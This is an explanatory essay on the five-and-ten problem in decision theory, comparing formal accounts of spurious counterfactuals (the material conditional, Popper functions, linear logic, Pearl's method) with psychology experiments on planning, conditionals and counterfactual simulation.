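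Ho and colleagues showed 161 people 12 mazes, each with seven movable obstacles in a new arrangement. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that, according to the formula, they should include. The result also held when the obstacles disappeared before participants started to move, and when the researchers asked about them after participants had planned but before they moved.

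To check whether people had simply remembered the obstacles near their route, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles mattered for planning but were far from the best route. They then showed 78 people two obstacles at a time and asked which one had been in the maze. The formula predicted which obstacles people remembered. It also explained more than any of ten alternative predictors, some based on step-by-step search and others on visual features of the maze.

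This kind of simplification could help with the five-and-ten problem. A person whose model contains only the two bills and their values takes the $10. Adding a prediction of their own choice makes the model larger and, if they then follow the faulty argument, leads them to take the $5. The formula therefore favours leaving out the prediction, which could also have kept the formal agent from its mistake. The maze experiments don't directly show that people do this, because participants could leave out only obstacles, not facts about themselves.

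The formula is also hard for an agent to apply to itself. It scores a model by what would happen if the agent used that model to plan. Researchers can work this out because they stand outside the maze, but an agent scoring its own models would have to know what would happen if it thought differently from how it actually will, which is another counterfactual about itself.

People also simplify a problem by splitting it into parts. MIT's *How the brain solves complicated problems* (2025) describes an experiment by Mahdi Ramadan, Cheng Tang and colleagues in which about 150 people tracked a hidden ball through a maze with four possible paths. Participants heard a sound as the ball reached each of two junctions, and had to work out its path from the timing. Following all four paths at once was too difficult, so they decided whether the ball had gone left or right at the first junction, and then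 followed only that side. If the next sound came at the wrong time, they sometimes went back to the side they had rejected, and did so more when they could rely on their memory of the sounds.

The researchers call this "counterfactual reasoning", although it concerns where the ball went, not what the person might have done. Going back can correct a mistake because the timing of the sound doesn't depend on which side the person followed. The agent that takes the $5 gets no such signal, because everything it can prove is consistent with its false estimate.

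### Who decides how much to think?

All of these theories risk explaining too much, because when people fall short of the best strategy, a researcher can always propose a hidden mental limit that makes their behaviour optimal after all. People's preference for inspecting steps in order, for example, might reflect some unknown limit, or it might just be a mistake. Researchers can reduce this risk by measuring the limits separately. In the experiment with the hidden ball, they tested how accurately each participant judged short intervals before starting the maze task, then used the results to predict the errors that different strategies would produce.

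Another objection is that deciding how much to think is itself a decision. Before imagining any traffic, Dev would have to work out how many samples to take. That calculation also takes time, so he would first have to decide whether it was worth doing, and so on without end. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about an agent that can turn left, turn right, or sit down and calculate which turn is better. For an ideal agent that already knows the answer, calculating only wastes time. A real person may not know, so calculating could help her, but she can't be sure it will be worth the effort.

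Because of this regress, people can't calculate every choice about how to calculate, but they can follow a rule they never chose, perhaps one that came from habit or evolution. The rule can be quite crude. If Dev always took three samples, he would lose only about 5% of his good choices on the short trips. If he always took one, he would lose about 17% on the long trips. The textbook mentions computer systems that adjust how precisely they calculate and do more computation when a lot is at stake. People could learn a rule like this without working out the value of each extra thought, and such a rule would explain the pattern in the 25 experiments.

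However, a fixed rule is reliable only in situations that suit it. In Huys and colleagues' experiment, people in every group tended to stop considering a sequence of moves once it reached a large loss, even though this lost them money in all but one group.

### Can anyone find a good shortcut?

Finding a good rule for simplifying a problem may be no easier than solving the original problem. Huys and colleagues note that even provably optimal pruning takes far too much computation. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe say the same about working out exactly which thoughts are worth having in a large decision tree. One of Ho and colleagues' mazes, with seven obstacles, has 2^7 = 128 possible simplified models. Making a plan from each model and testing it in the full maze would take much more work than just solving the full maze. Ho and colleagues deliberately leave open how people find the right simplification.

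The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, one of the researchers behind the party and pizza calculations, and several colleagues have made this objection. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that even moderately large cases can't be solved in practice. In 2011, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij argued that ideal reasoning with probabilities is intractable and that even approximating it well can be. In later work, van Rooij and others argued that choosing a good set of shortcuts can also be intractable, and that appealing to evolution or learning doesn't remove the difficulty.

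Suppose a person distinguishes situations by ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 kinds of situation. If she has two shortcuts and can use either in each kind, there are 2^1,024 ways to assign a shortcut to every kind. No amount of trial and error, by one person or a whole species, could test them all. But if the best shortcut in one kind of situation doesn't depend on what she does in the others, she only has to learn which shortcut is better in each of the 1,024 kinds. If similar situations also call for the same shortcut, she has even less to learn.

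Intractability results don't show that people can't learn good shortcuts, because they usually concern the hardest cases of a problem, and everyday cases may be much easier. But anyone who relies on this reply has to specify what makes everyday cases easier. Saying that people only approximate isn't enough, because approximating can be just as hard.

In *Learning From Small Samples*, Simsek and Buckmann (2015) found that a few examples are enough to make substantial progress in learning three kinds of simple shortcut: using a single clue, going through clues in order until one separates the options, and counting the clues in favour of each option.

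Suppose a visitor to a new city is choosing between two restaurants, one of which has a queue outside. The one with the queue is better 80% of the time, but she doesn't know whether a queue is a good or a bad sign. One past comparison teaches her the right lesson with probability 0.8, so she will then choose correctly 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, up from 50% when guessing. With three past comparisons, she will be right 74% of the time, and no amount of experience with queues can take her above 80%.

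She learns quickly because she is already looking at the queue. If she also had to consider the colour of the door, the number of letters in the restaurant's name and countless other things, she could not tell from a few examples which ones mattered.

### What settles which things are relevant?

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty in writing logical rules for action. Moving a cup changes the cup's location but almost nothing else, and they wanted to express this without listing every unchanged fact. Philosophers later broadened this "frame problem" into the question of how anyone can pick out what is relevant without first examining everything.

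Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. It proves that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, but the bomb goes off as it starts a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The designers then build a third robot that separates relevant effects from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant facts so that it can ignore them.

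Johannes Jaeger, John Vervaeke and their colleagues argue that a computation needs a well-defined problem, and that turning an open-ended world into such a problem cannot itself be a computation. In their view, living things can do this because they must keep themselves alive, so some parts of the world matter to them.

The researchers who studied the hidden ball also trained an artificial neural network on the task. When they prevented it from following every path at once, it began to split the problem and revisit rejected paths, much as people did. This suggests that a limited system can learn such shortcuts through training, without first comparing every possible one. But it doesn't answer Jaeger and Vervaeke, because the researchers had already given the network a maze, a set of signals and a goal. In the human experiments too, the experimenters had decided what could be relevant before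 anyone began to plan. Ho and colleagues gave participants seven obstacles to consider, and Huys and colleagues gave them six boxes.

Even so, the claim that no computation could find what is relevant seems too strong. People probably do this without applying an explicit definition of relevance, and a computation wouldn't need one either. It could rely on associations that have worked before, as cached values do when they bring a familiar dinner to mind. Such a process would sometimes pick out the wrong things, as people do. Most participants who saw Birnbaum's lotteries in the grouped display chose the worse one, although they had all the information they needed. A theory of how people judge relevance has to explain why they usually notice what matters, and it should also predict mistakes like these.

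## Does the everyday meaning of "if" block the faulty argument?

*Uncertain deductive reasoning*, by Pfeifer and Kleiter, uses a fair die to show how odd the "if" of formal logic is. If the die shows a three, it certainly doesn't show an even number. Yet the material conditional "if it's a three, then it's even" is false only when the die shows a three, so it is true for five of the six possible rolls. The spurious proof relies on this same "if", so this particular argument can't lead people who use a different "if" to the $5.

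### The Ramsey test

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described an alternative in a 1929 footnote. He wrote that two people arguing about whether q will happen if p does are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. In what philosophers now call the Ramsey test, one supposes that p is true, adjusts one's other beliefs to fit, and judges how likely q then is. Pfeifer (2013), in *The new psychology of reasoning*, points out that people who quote the footnote usually omit its last sentence, where Ramsey says that these degrees of belief become void if p turns out false.

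Suppose that a pack contains 100 cards. One has a red circle, four have blue circles, and the other 95 have squares. Someone draws a card at random and says, "If it has a circle, it's red." The probability of this statement depends on what "if" means:

| Reading | How to work it out | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material conditional | Every card counts in favour except the four blue circles | 96% |
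| Ramsey test | One of the five circles is red | 20% |
| "It has a circle and it's red" | One card in the whole pack | 1% |

The first two answers differ because all 95 squares support the statement on the material reading but are irrelevant under the Ramsey test.

With the Ramsey test, the spurious proof fails where it relies on the first part of an "if" statement being false. To judge "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing", we suppose that the agent takes the $10 and check what the universe program then pays, which is $10. The statement is therefore false, even if the agent is going to take the $5. Löb's theorem no longer applies, because it requires a proof that the statement would be true if it were provable.

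### Which "if" people use

Two research groups independently tested these readings in 2003. Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003), in *The Meaning(s) of “If”*, described packs of 2,000 cards, each with a red or blue A or B. They asked how likely the statement "If a card has an A, then it is red" was to be true. The four packs lead to these answers under each reading:

| Red As | Blue As | Ramsey test | "A and red" | Material conditional |
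| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 100 | 90% | 45% | 95% |
| 900 | 900 | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% | 4.5% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 5% | 95% |

In an experiment with 61 school students and another with more than 2,000 people online, estimates depended mainly on what proportion of the As were red. In the online experiment, 52% of participants gave the statement exactly the same probability as they gave to an A being red. Another 10% gave the statement the same probability as they gave to drawing a red A from the whole pack.

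The question asked whether the statement would hold for ten cards drawn at random, so the percentages in the table aren't strictly the right answers. But the first and last packs both contain 100 blue As, the only cards that count against the statement on the material reading. Anyone using that reading should therefore treat the two packs alike, however many cards are drawn. In a third experiment, Oberauer and Wilhelm asked 2,198 people directly whether the rule was true of the pack. For the first pack, 21% said yes, compared with 12% for the last.

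In *Conditionals and conditional probability* (2003), the other group, Evans, Handley and Over, also rejected the material reading. Half of their participants used the conditional probability, and most of the rest used the probability of "A and B".

Psychologists disagree about how to explain this minority. Pfeifer suggests that some of them start the right calculation but forget to divide by the number of As. Over and Evans (2003), in *The probability of conditionals*, likewise explain both answers with a single two-stage Ramsey test. Oberauer, Geiger and colleagues (2007), in *Two meanings of "if"?*, ruled out two other explanations and suggested that some people really treat "if" as "and". Practice seems to help. In a dice experiment that Pfeifer describes, the share of answers matching the conditional probability rose from around 40% to nearly 80%, mostly because people stopped answering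 with "and". In Pfeifer's own experiment with 20 students, the share rose from 38% in the first three tasks to 83% in the last three. Only 0.3% of the students' answers fitted the material conditional.

The "and" reading would block the spurious proof too, since "I take the $10 and get nothing" is false for someone who takes the $5. But it would be a bad basis for choosing, because "I take the $10 and get $10" is false for that person as well.

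Later studies extended these findings beyond cards and dice. Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found support for the Ramsey test in three experiments on causal statements and related counterfactuals (*The probability of causal conditionals*). *What is required for the truth of a general conditional?* (Wang, Over and Liang, 2022) reports that earlier studies generally agree, though some studies of causal statements found this result only when the first part of the statement makes the second more likely. That exception hardly matters for the banknotes, since taking the $10 makes having $10 much more likely.

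### Does a false first part make people accept an "if"?

The faulty argument goes from "the agent doesn't take the $10" to "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". Its form is "not A, therefore if A then B", which is valid for the material conditional. Pfeifer (2012), in *Experiments on Aristotle’s Thesis*, seems to have tested this form on 40 students. The argument printed in his table of results is different, but the predictions beside it fit this one. Of the students, 5% accepted the conclusion as true, 30% called it false and 65% said that one couldn't tell.

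The same students judged the sentence "It is not the case that: if Ida knocks, then Ida does not knock." On the material reading, the part after the colon is true whenever Ida doesn't knock, so one can't tell whether the whole sentence is true without knowing whether she knocks. But 78% of the students said the sentence was guaranteed to be true, and only 5% said one couldn't tell. Pfeifer also gave sentences of this kind to 141 psychology students who had learned the material conditional a week earlier, and their most common answer didn't fit the material reading either.

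These results make it unlikely that people would find the spurious proof persuasive in ordinary language. They don't show why people take the $10, because the participants judged sentences about cards and visitors, not about their own choices. Someone who takes the $10 may not think in "if" sentences at all.

### Is the five-and-ten problem just the wrong "if"?

Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, says in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* that theorists used the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one so they could keep using proof-based systems. He thinks it unsurprising that this has limits, and expects almost any other kind of system to avoid the problem.

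The researcher Jessica Taylor replied that an agent using conditional probabilities could be certain that it takes the $5, which would leave the expected value of taking the $10 undefined. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had realised, but he still thought it was hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

Taylor's objection also applies to the Ramsey test. If someone removes all five circles from the pack of 100 cards, the material reading gives "if it has a circle, it's red" a probability of 100%, but the suppositional reading gives 0/0. Ramsey wrote about people who are "both in doubt as to p", and an agent certain of taking the $5 isn't in doubt about the $10. Very small probabilities also cause trouble, as in the cosmic-ray example. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* warns more generally that estimates conditional on improbable events are less accurate.

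The philosopher Ernest Adams suggested setting the conditional probability to 1 by default whenever the "if" part has probability 0. An agent choosing between banknotes, if sure it won't take the $10, would then be certain that taking the $10 pays $10 and equally certain that it doesn't. Pfeifer objects that these two probabilities should add up to 1. The default also brings back the original problem, since the agent would be certain of any claim about what happens if it takes the $10.

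People may seldom consider cases where the probability is 0/0. In the last task of Pfeifer's experiment with 20 students, three sides of a die showed white circles and the other three were covered. The students judged the statement "If the side facing up shows a square, then the side shows black." In a follow-up study with similar tasks, none of the participants considered that there might be no squares at all. Most imagined that the hidden sides were all black squares or all white squares. They assumed the "if" part could be true before judging the "then" part, though this was easy to do because they couldn't see the hidden sides.

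### Taking conditional probabilities as basic

One way to avoid dividing by zero is not to define conditional probability by division. The philosopher Karl Popper instead treated it as the basic notion, with rules of its own, and mathematicians call functions that obey these rules Popper functions. Pfeifer favours a related approach from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. An important rule in such systems is:

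P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | A and C)

Let C be everything the agent knows, A its taking the $10, and B its getting $10. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the rule becomes 0 = 0 × P(B | A and C). This holds for any value of P(B | A and C), so the probability of getting $10 if the agent takes it is now defined but can be anything from 0 to 1.

An agent could therefore be certain of taking the $5 and also believe, correctly, that taking the $10 would pay $10. But if it chose by expected utility, it would take the $10, and its certainty would have been mistaken. If it believed instead that taking the $10 would pay nothing, it would take the $5, and its certainty would be justified. Popper functions permit both sets of beliefs, but only the second, which gives the $10 the wrong value, matches what the agent then does.

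A logical connection between the two parts of a conditional can settle its probability. In Pfeifer's example, being bankrupt excludes being a billionaire, so the probability that Bill Gates is a billionaire if he is bankrupt is 0, however sure we are that he isn't bankrupt. The universe program could settle the value of the $10 in the same way. But if the agent also treats its own program as a matter of logic, taking the $10 contradicts what it knows. Popper's rules give every statement a probability of 1 conditional on a contradiction.

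Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* gives a stricter rule that selects the right value in the basic problem. EDT means choosing by conditioning, and the agent does this by consulting an imaginary device that compares conditional probabilities. If the device could answer arbitrarily about acts with probability 0, the agent might always take the $5. Taylor therefore requires the device's answers to be a limit of answers from cases in which every possible set of answers has some positive probability. In each of these cases the agent has a small chance ε of taking the $10, and taking it always pays $10. The probability of getting $10 if it takes the $10 is therefore ε/ε = 1, and stays 1 as ε shrinks towards zero. Taylor proves that the agent then always takes the $10.

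This works because only the device's answers vary. In the cosmic-ray example, the value of the right path approaches −100 if the chance of going right while healthy shrinks to zero first, and 10 if the chance of damage does. So someone has to decide which small probabilities to consider before a limit can give the right answer. Taylor also noted that her extension of the method to more than two actions sometimes fails.

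### Logics that tolerate contradictions

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If an agent can prove that it takes the $5 and then supposes that it takes the $10, it can derive any payoff. Paraconsistent logics drop this rule, so a contradiction need not make everything else provable.

Dropping the rule doesn't by itself remove the vacuous step from the spurious proof. The material conditional "if X then Y" means "not X, or Y". In the Logic of Paradox, a paraconsistent system, "the agent doesn't take the $10" still implies "the agent doesn't take the $10, or it gets nothing". This logic blocks only the further step from that statement and "the agent takes the $10" to "it gets nothing". The agent in *Embedded Agency* never needs that step, because it acts as soon as it finds a proof of the conditional. A designer would also have to replace the "if", and would then need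 rules that let the agent prove the true statement about the $10.

Counterpossibles are conditionals whose first part is impossible, and philosophers have several accounts of them. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* mentions some that compare impossible worlds by how similar they are to ours, and others that extend causal models to mathematical facts. An agent that maximises expected utility also needs probabilities, which are hard to combine with contradictions. If "A and not A" has probability 1 under some supposition, then "A" and "not A" each seem to have probability 1, but under the usual rules the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Kocurek answers that the theorist and the agent may use "not" in different senses. The theorist's probabilities can then obey the usual rules even while the agent supposes something impossible.

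This makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't tell the agent what number to use for the $10. Kocurek says that arguably no ranking of impossible worlds works in every case, and suggests designing rankings for particular uses or letting artificial agents learn them. He also argues that people rarely face this difficulty, because a person who doesn't know exactly how she decides can suppose that she decides in some other way without supposing anything impossible. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong prefers to avoid contradictions by having the agent forget some of what it knows about itself.

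### Linear logic

Linear logic treats statements as resources, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains. In classical logic one can use a statement as often as one likes, but in linear logic using a statement normally uses it up. For example, a rule that turns $1 into a chocolate bar leaves the buyer with the bar but without the dollar.

Taylor used this to model the choice between the banknotes. One rule turns "start" into "end, with $5", and another turns "start" into "end, with $10". The agent has only one "start", so it can use only one of the rules. It looks for the proof that ends with the most money, which uses the second rule, and takes the $10. To represent the agent's program, Taylor added rules under which taking a banknote reveals that the program returns that banknote. The agent can't use these rules until it has acted, so it can't use them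 to predict its own choice.

This model gives the $10 its right value, but mainly because Taylor wrote that value into the second rule. The agent can still misjudge the value if it somehow learns beforehand that its program returns the $5. Assuming that it takes the $10 would then produce a contradiction, from which the agent in Taylor's model could prove that it gets $1,000,000. An agent that looks for the highest sum it can guarantee would choose the right bill because of this absurd estimate, and the information about its program couldn't have been correct. An agent that avoided the $10 because the contradiction also implies the worst possible outcome would take the $5 and make the information true.

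Taylor says the proof-search method prevents this second result, and that her solution is essentially an earlier one that relied on the order of the search. In her exchange with Leong, she adds that she designed the model to be a precise framework in which an agent has choices and also believes its choices match the output of a particular program, not to solve the problem of spurious counterfactuals.

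## What do people change and keep fixed when they imagine acting otherwise?

Taylor wrote the value of the $10 into her agent's rules, but people have to get it some other way. Many psychologists think they use mental simulation, which means running an internal model of a situation forward to see what would happen. On this view, a person judges an act she isn't going to perform by making a small change to her model of the actual situation and running it.

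Ordinary decisions depend on imagining what would happen if one acted otherwise. *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* (Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011) describes a pedestrian who thinks that she will get hit if she crosses in front of a car and be safe if she waits. She waits, so the first thought becomes a counterfactual, but she needed it in order to choose. Decision theorists usually start with a function that gives the consequence of every act, and they seldom ask where it comes from. Simulation is one way people could supply it.

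### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's method for interventions, which cuts the arrows leading into an act, is the middle part of a longer method for counterfactuals:

1. Use what actually happened to update beliefs about the background conditions (abduction).
2. Set the act to its imagined value and leave the background conditions alone (action).
3. Work out what follows (prediction).

When Anna comes home soaked, the first step raises her probability of rain from 30% to 100%. She then imagines having the umbrella, keeps the rain fixed, and concludes that she would have stayed dry, which is worth 6 to her instead of 0. If she had skipped the first step, she would still think rain only 30% likely and would value having the umbrella at 8.1.

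Now suppose an agent has taken the $5. In the first step, it learns that both bills are genuine and that its program led it to the $5. In the second, it imagines taking the $10 but changes nothing about its program. In the third, it applies the rule that it gets whichever bill it takes, and concludes that it would have got $10. The agent chose badly, but it values the other bill correctly. This works even if the agent is certain that it took the $5, because none of the steps involves dividing by the probability of taking the $10.

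The imagined situation is odd because the program returns $5 but the agent takes $10. Pearl's method allows this because it cuts the link between the program's output and the agent's action. As before, someone must first have drawn the links.

### Colliding balls

Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, propose that people go through similar steps when they judge causes. In a typical clip from their experiments, billiard balls A and B collide, and B rolls through a gate. To decide whether A caused this, a viewer takes in what happened, removes A from the scene while keeping everything else, and imagines where B would have gone. In the model's notation:

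P(A → e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(A))

Here S is everything that actually happened, e is the actual outcome and e′ is the outcome without A. The more certain the viewer is that the outcome would have been different without A, the more strongly she should agree that A caused e.

Viewers can't be certain where B would have gone, so the researchers run the imagined scene many times in a physics program like those used in video games. From the moment the balls would have collided, the program slightly changes B's direction at random at each step. Nothing before that moment changes. If B misses the gate in three runs out of four, the model assigns a 75% probability that A caused B to go through.

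*Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes an experiment in which one group judged whether ball A had caused ball B to go through a gate, and another judged whether B would have missed the gate without A. Across 18 animations, the two groups' average answers had a correlation of 0.96.

To test whether people judge causes only by looking at which ball pushed which, the researchers made pairs of clips in which the balls collided in exactly the same way and B missed the gate. In one clip, B would have gone in if A had not been there, and in the other, something would have blocked it anyway. People said that A had prevented B from going in when they saw the first clip but not the second, so they must have considered something that didn't happen.

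### Watching people trace the other path

People's eye movements are more direct evidence of simulation. In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues recorded where 30 people looked while watching 18 clips of collisions. Ten people judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A. Another ten were asked, with no counterfactual wording, whether A had caused or prevented the outcome. The last ten only judged how clearly B had missed the gate or whether it had gone through the middle.

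Before the collision, 22% of the first group's eye movements ended near the path B would have taken without A. The figure was only 6% for the group asked about the outcome, but 23% for the group asked about causes, even though nobody had told that group to imagine A's absence. People asked about causes also looked at this path more when it was hard to tell whether B would have gone in.

When B would have only just gone in or only just missed, people leaned towards thinking that it would have missed. The people judging causes leaned the same way, as we would expect if they were running the same simulation. The model also fitted the causal judgements better for people who looked more at the imagined path, with a correlation of 0.79, although this figure comes from only ten people.

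The balls had not yet collided, so these people were strictly imagining a future, but Gerstenberg and colleagues argue that this still counts as counterfactual simulation. The timing is useful for a theory of choice, since a chooser also has to imagine each outcome before anything has happened.

The experiment also bears on the 0/0 problem. Ball A was present in every clip, so someone who relied only on how often B went in without A in clips like these would have had no cases to count. Participants could answer easily because they knew how balls roll. Similarly, a person who has never taken the smaller of two bills can know what taking it would get her because she knows how money works.

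However, we can't tell from these clips whether people avoid the mistake that conditioning produces, because ball A's presence wasn't a sign of anything else, such as a narrower gate. To test this, an experimenter would have to show many clips in which A usually appeared when the gate was narrow, then ask what would have happened in a particular clip if A had been absent. Someone who conditioned would imagine a wider gate, while someone who intervened would keep the gate as it was.

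### Removing, nudging and replacing

Even with three balls, people can imagine events going differently in more than one way. Suppose one ball hits a second, which knocks a third through the gate. If the second ball had not been there, the first would probably have knocked the third in anyway. A viewer who imagines only removing the second ball should give it little credit, but people give it a fair amount.

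Gerstenberg and colleagues explain this with a different imagined change, in which the second ball starts in a slightly different place. The third ball would then have gone through the gate at a slightly different point or time, so the second ball affected how the outcome came about. By contrast, when a ball knocks away an obstacle without touching the ball that goes in, people give it relatively little credit. Removing the ball that hit the obstacle would probably have changed the outcome, but slightly shifting where it started would have changed nothing. The full model combines these two tests with two others, which check whether a ball would have been enough by itself and whether it would still have mattered if the other balls had started elsewhere.

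More changes are possible when people are involved. Gerstenberg points out that we can imagine a person being absent, having a different intention, or being replaced by somebody else. The law uses more than one of these changes. Under the "but-for" test, a court asks what would have happened without the defendant's action, and under the "reasonable person" test, it asks how a reasonable person would have acted in the defendant's place.

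Only some of these changes help us compare the two bills. We have to change which bill the chooser takes and keep the bills the same. If we remove the chooser, nobody takes either bill. If we replace her with someone sensible, we learn that a sensible person takes the $10, but not what taking the $5 would have paid.

### Which changes come to mind

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a "simulation heuristic" in 1982, under which people judge events by how easily they can imagine them. In one of their studies, people read about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car at a junction. Some read that he had driven home by an unusual route, and others that he had left work unusually early. When they completed the thought "if only…", people tended to change the unusual detail and rarely changed the normal one. Nobody suggested that Mr Jones could have reached the junction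 two or three seconds earlier, although that would have saved him too.

Byrne (2016) observes in *Counterfactual Thought* that people spontaneously create alternatives to what happened. They tend to change unusual events and things that someone could control. Vittorio Girotto and his colleagues (1991) told people about a man who was delayed several times and got home too late to save his wife. People more often imagined that he hadn't stopped at a bar than that he hadn't met an obstacle on the road.

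People also tend to change the most recent event. Suppose two players win a prize only if their coins match, and the first coin lands heads and the second tails. People more readily imagine the second coin landing heads than the first landing tails, although either change would have won the prize.

The tendency to imagine changing controllable events seems useful for making choices, because people's own acts are among the few things they can change. Michael Morris and Paul Moore (2000) found that pilots reporting near misses described what they could have done better and then what they planned to do next time. The tendency to imagine changing unusual events is more of a handicap. A driver whose usual route is slow may seldom imagine taking another, because an ordinary journey doesn't prompt the thought.

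These preferences mostly affect which alternatives people think of, much as cached values affect which dinners come to mind. They matter less when people have both bills in front of them, because the choice then depends on whether they keep the right things fixed while they imagine taking each one.

### Keeping some causes and redrawing others

Lucas and Kemp (2012), in *A unified theory of counterfactual reasoning*, argued that Pearl's highly influential account has shortcomings as a theory of how people think. Their later model, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, builds on Pearl's work and fits people's inferences better than several alternatives. Pearl's account keeps every background condition as it was, while in their model each condition either keeps its actual value or gets a new one, drawn at random according to how likely each value was to begin with.

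Suppose Dev turns down a bet that a die will land on six, and it does. By Pearl's method, he would certainly have won if he had bet, since betting doesn't affect the die. If Dev imagines an entirely new roll, his chance of winning is only 1/6. If he keeps the actual roll with 80% probability and otherwise imagines a new one, his chance is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/6, or about 83%.

This looseness wouldn't normally lead anyone to take the $5. Suppose a person keeps the amount on each bill with a probability of 80% and otherwise imagines a random bill, worth m dollars on average. She values the larger bill at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × m and the smaller at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × m. The difference is $4 whatever m is, so imprecise simulation shrinks the original $5 difference but doesn't reverse it, as long as she treats both acts alike. The order could reverse if what she changed depended on which act she was imagining,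 as it does in a spurious counterfactual.

Lucas and Kemp's model allows for such dependence, because it distinguishes imagining that someone brings an event about from imagining that someone observes it. On a dry day, Anna's neighbour might say that if he had seen her with an umbrella, the forecast would have been worse. Philosophers call this backtracking, because the reasoning runs from the imagined act back to its causes. People sometimes reason this way, so any explanation of why they take the $10 has to allow for it.

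Researchers haven't settled on one model of counterfactual reasoning. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment about a realistic situation with uncertain causes, some close to the effect and others further back. A new model, the Exogenous Sampler, matched people's answers as well as the leading models did, and it also specifies the mental steps people might take to reach them. But none of the models accounted for all of the results.

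### Imagining oneself blind

The person in Demski and Garrabrant's example is backtracking when she thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5. She imagines the act, looks for a cause and finds an absurd one. She can still judge the bill's value correctly, because a blind person who takes a $5 bill still has $5.

The danger comes from counting what the cause would do to her as part of the value of the act. Suppose that she would pay $1 million to avoid being blind:

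| What she imagines | Counting only the money | Counting the blindness too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She plans to take the $10, and would take the $5 only if blind | $10 against $5: takes the $10 | $10 against −$999,995: takes the $10 |
| She plans to take the $5, and would take the $10 only if blind | $5 against $10: takes the $10 | $5 against −$999,990: takes the $5 |

She takes the $5 only in the last case, which works like the cosmic-ray example. An absurd cause is therefore harmless as long as she doesn't attribute its effects to the act.

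Perhaps people take the $10 because they simulate only the external consequences that Demski and Garrabrant mention and leave out their own reasoning. The ball experiments fit this idea loosely, because people who imagined the scene without ball A didn't need to explain why it was missing.

But it seems better to draw the line between an act's causes and its effects than between the person and the world. Someone imagining a different act should keep what came before it as it was and follow everything that comes after, including changes in herself. A driver who is offered a second glass of wine, for example, should imagine its effect on her own judgement an hour later, or she will underestimate the danger. She can leave out whatever would have led her to accept the wine. Pearl's method draws the line in the same place, and so does the ball model, which adds noise only once the imagined scene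 departs from the real one. Whether people really cut their own acts off from their causes is a separate question, which experiments on choice have tested more directly.

The writer Akira Pyinya has suggested, on the contrary, that people do place themselves in the imagined scene, so that anxiety can make them take the $5. This may well happen, but it isn't always a mistake. Someone who would feel awful for an hour after taking the larger bill in front of a stranger is right to count that feeling as an effect of the act, and may reasonably decide that the extra $5 isn't worth it.

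She would be making the formal agent's error if she expected the anxiety only because she didn't expect to take the $10. For example, she might think, "I'd never take the bigger one, so I'd have to be in a real panic to do it", and then treat the panic as a reason not to take it. People who avoid parties or never speak at meetings may sometimes reason this way, though I know of no experiment that distinguishes this reasoning from an accurate forecast of anxiety.

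### From billiard balls to one's own choices

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which people watch balls on a screen, where their thoughts don't affect how the balls roll. But when a person simulates her own choice, the simulation helps determine what she does, which is what causes the trouble in the five-and-ten problem.

Researchers have taken one step in this direction by studying how people judge other people's decisions. In an experiment that Gerstenberg describes, a red figure tries to reach a star in time, and a blue figure moves a block out of its way. People held blue less responsible when a gap in the wall would have let red reach the star anyway, which they could only see by imagining red choosing a different route. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about social agents*, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, extends the model to agents who decide which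 path to take. People can therefore include someone else's reasoning in a simulation when they need to, so an inability to imagine reasoning is less likely to be why they take the $10, although these experiments don't test whether people can also imagine their own reasoning going differently.

People also need a rule for what to change when they simulate an alternative. In these experiments, the researchers usually supplied one by asking what would have happened if ball A had been absent. The right change is less obvious when people judge that something happened because an event didn't occur. If ball B went through the gate because A failed to hit it, the viewer has to imagine A hitting B, which could have happened at many angles and speeds. *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission* lists what must be settled in such cases, starting with which variables are relevant and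 what values they could take. Gerstenberg likewise treats as open questions how people choose the appropriate change and which parts of the world they ignore when they simulate it.

Under Di Tillio and colleagues' rule, a reasoner keeps every general belief that actual events haven't refuted and applies it to the imagined case. We know that a hand held in a fire would burn, because fires have burned things many times and experience has refuted contrary beliefs. We have no idea what would happen without gravity, because nobody has tested any of the possible answers. Questions such as what would have happened if the American government had rescued the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 fall in between, because we have some relevant experience but no close match.

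By this rule, the $10 should be as easy as the fire, since anyone who has used money has plenty of evidence that a $10 bill is worth $10. But the belief "if I take the $10 *this time*, I get nothing" is also unrefuted, and taking the $5 won't refute it. The rule therefore gives the right answer only if a person starts out giving very little weight to such narrow exceptions. People generally seem to do this. Someone who has spent hundreds of banknotes doesn't take seriously the idea that this one is worthless only if she picks it up.

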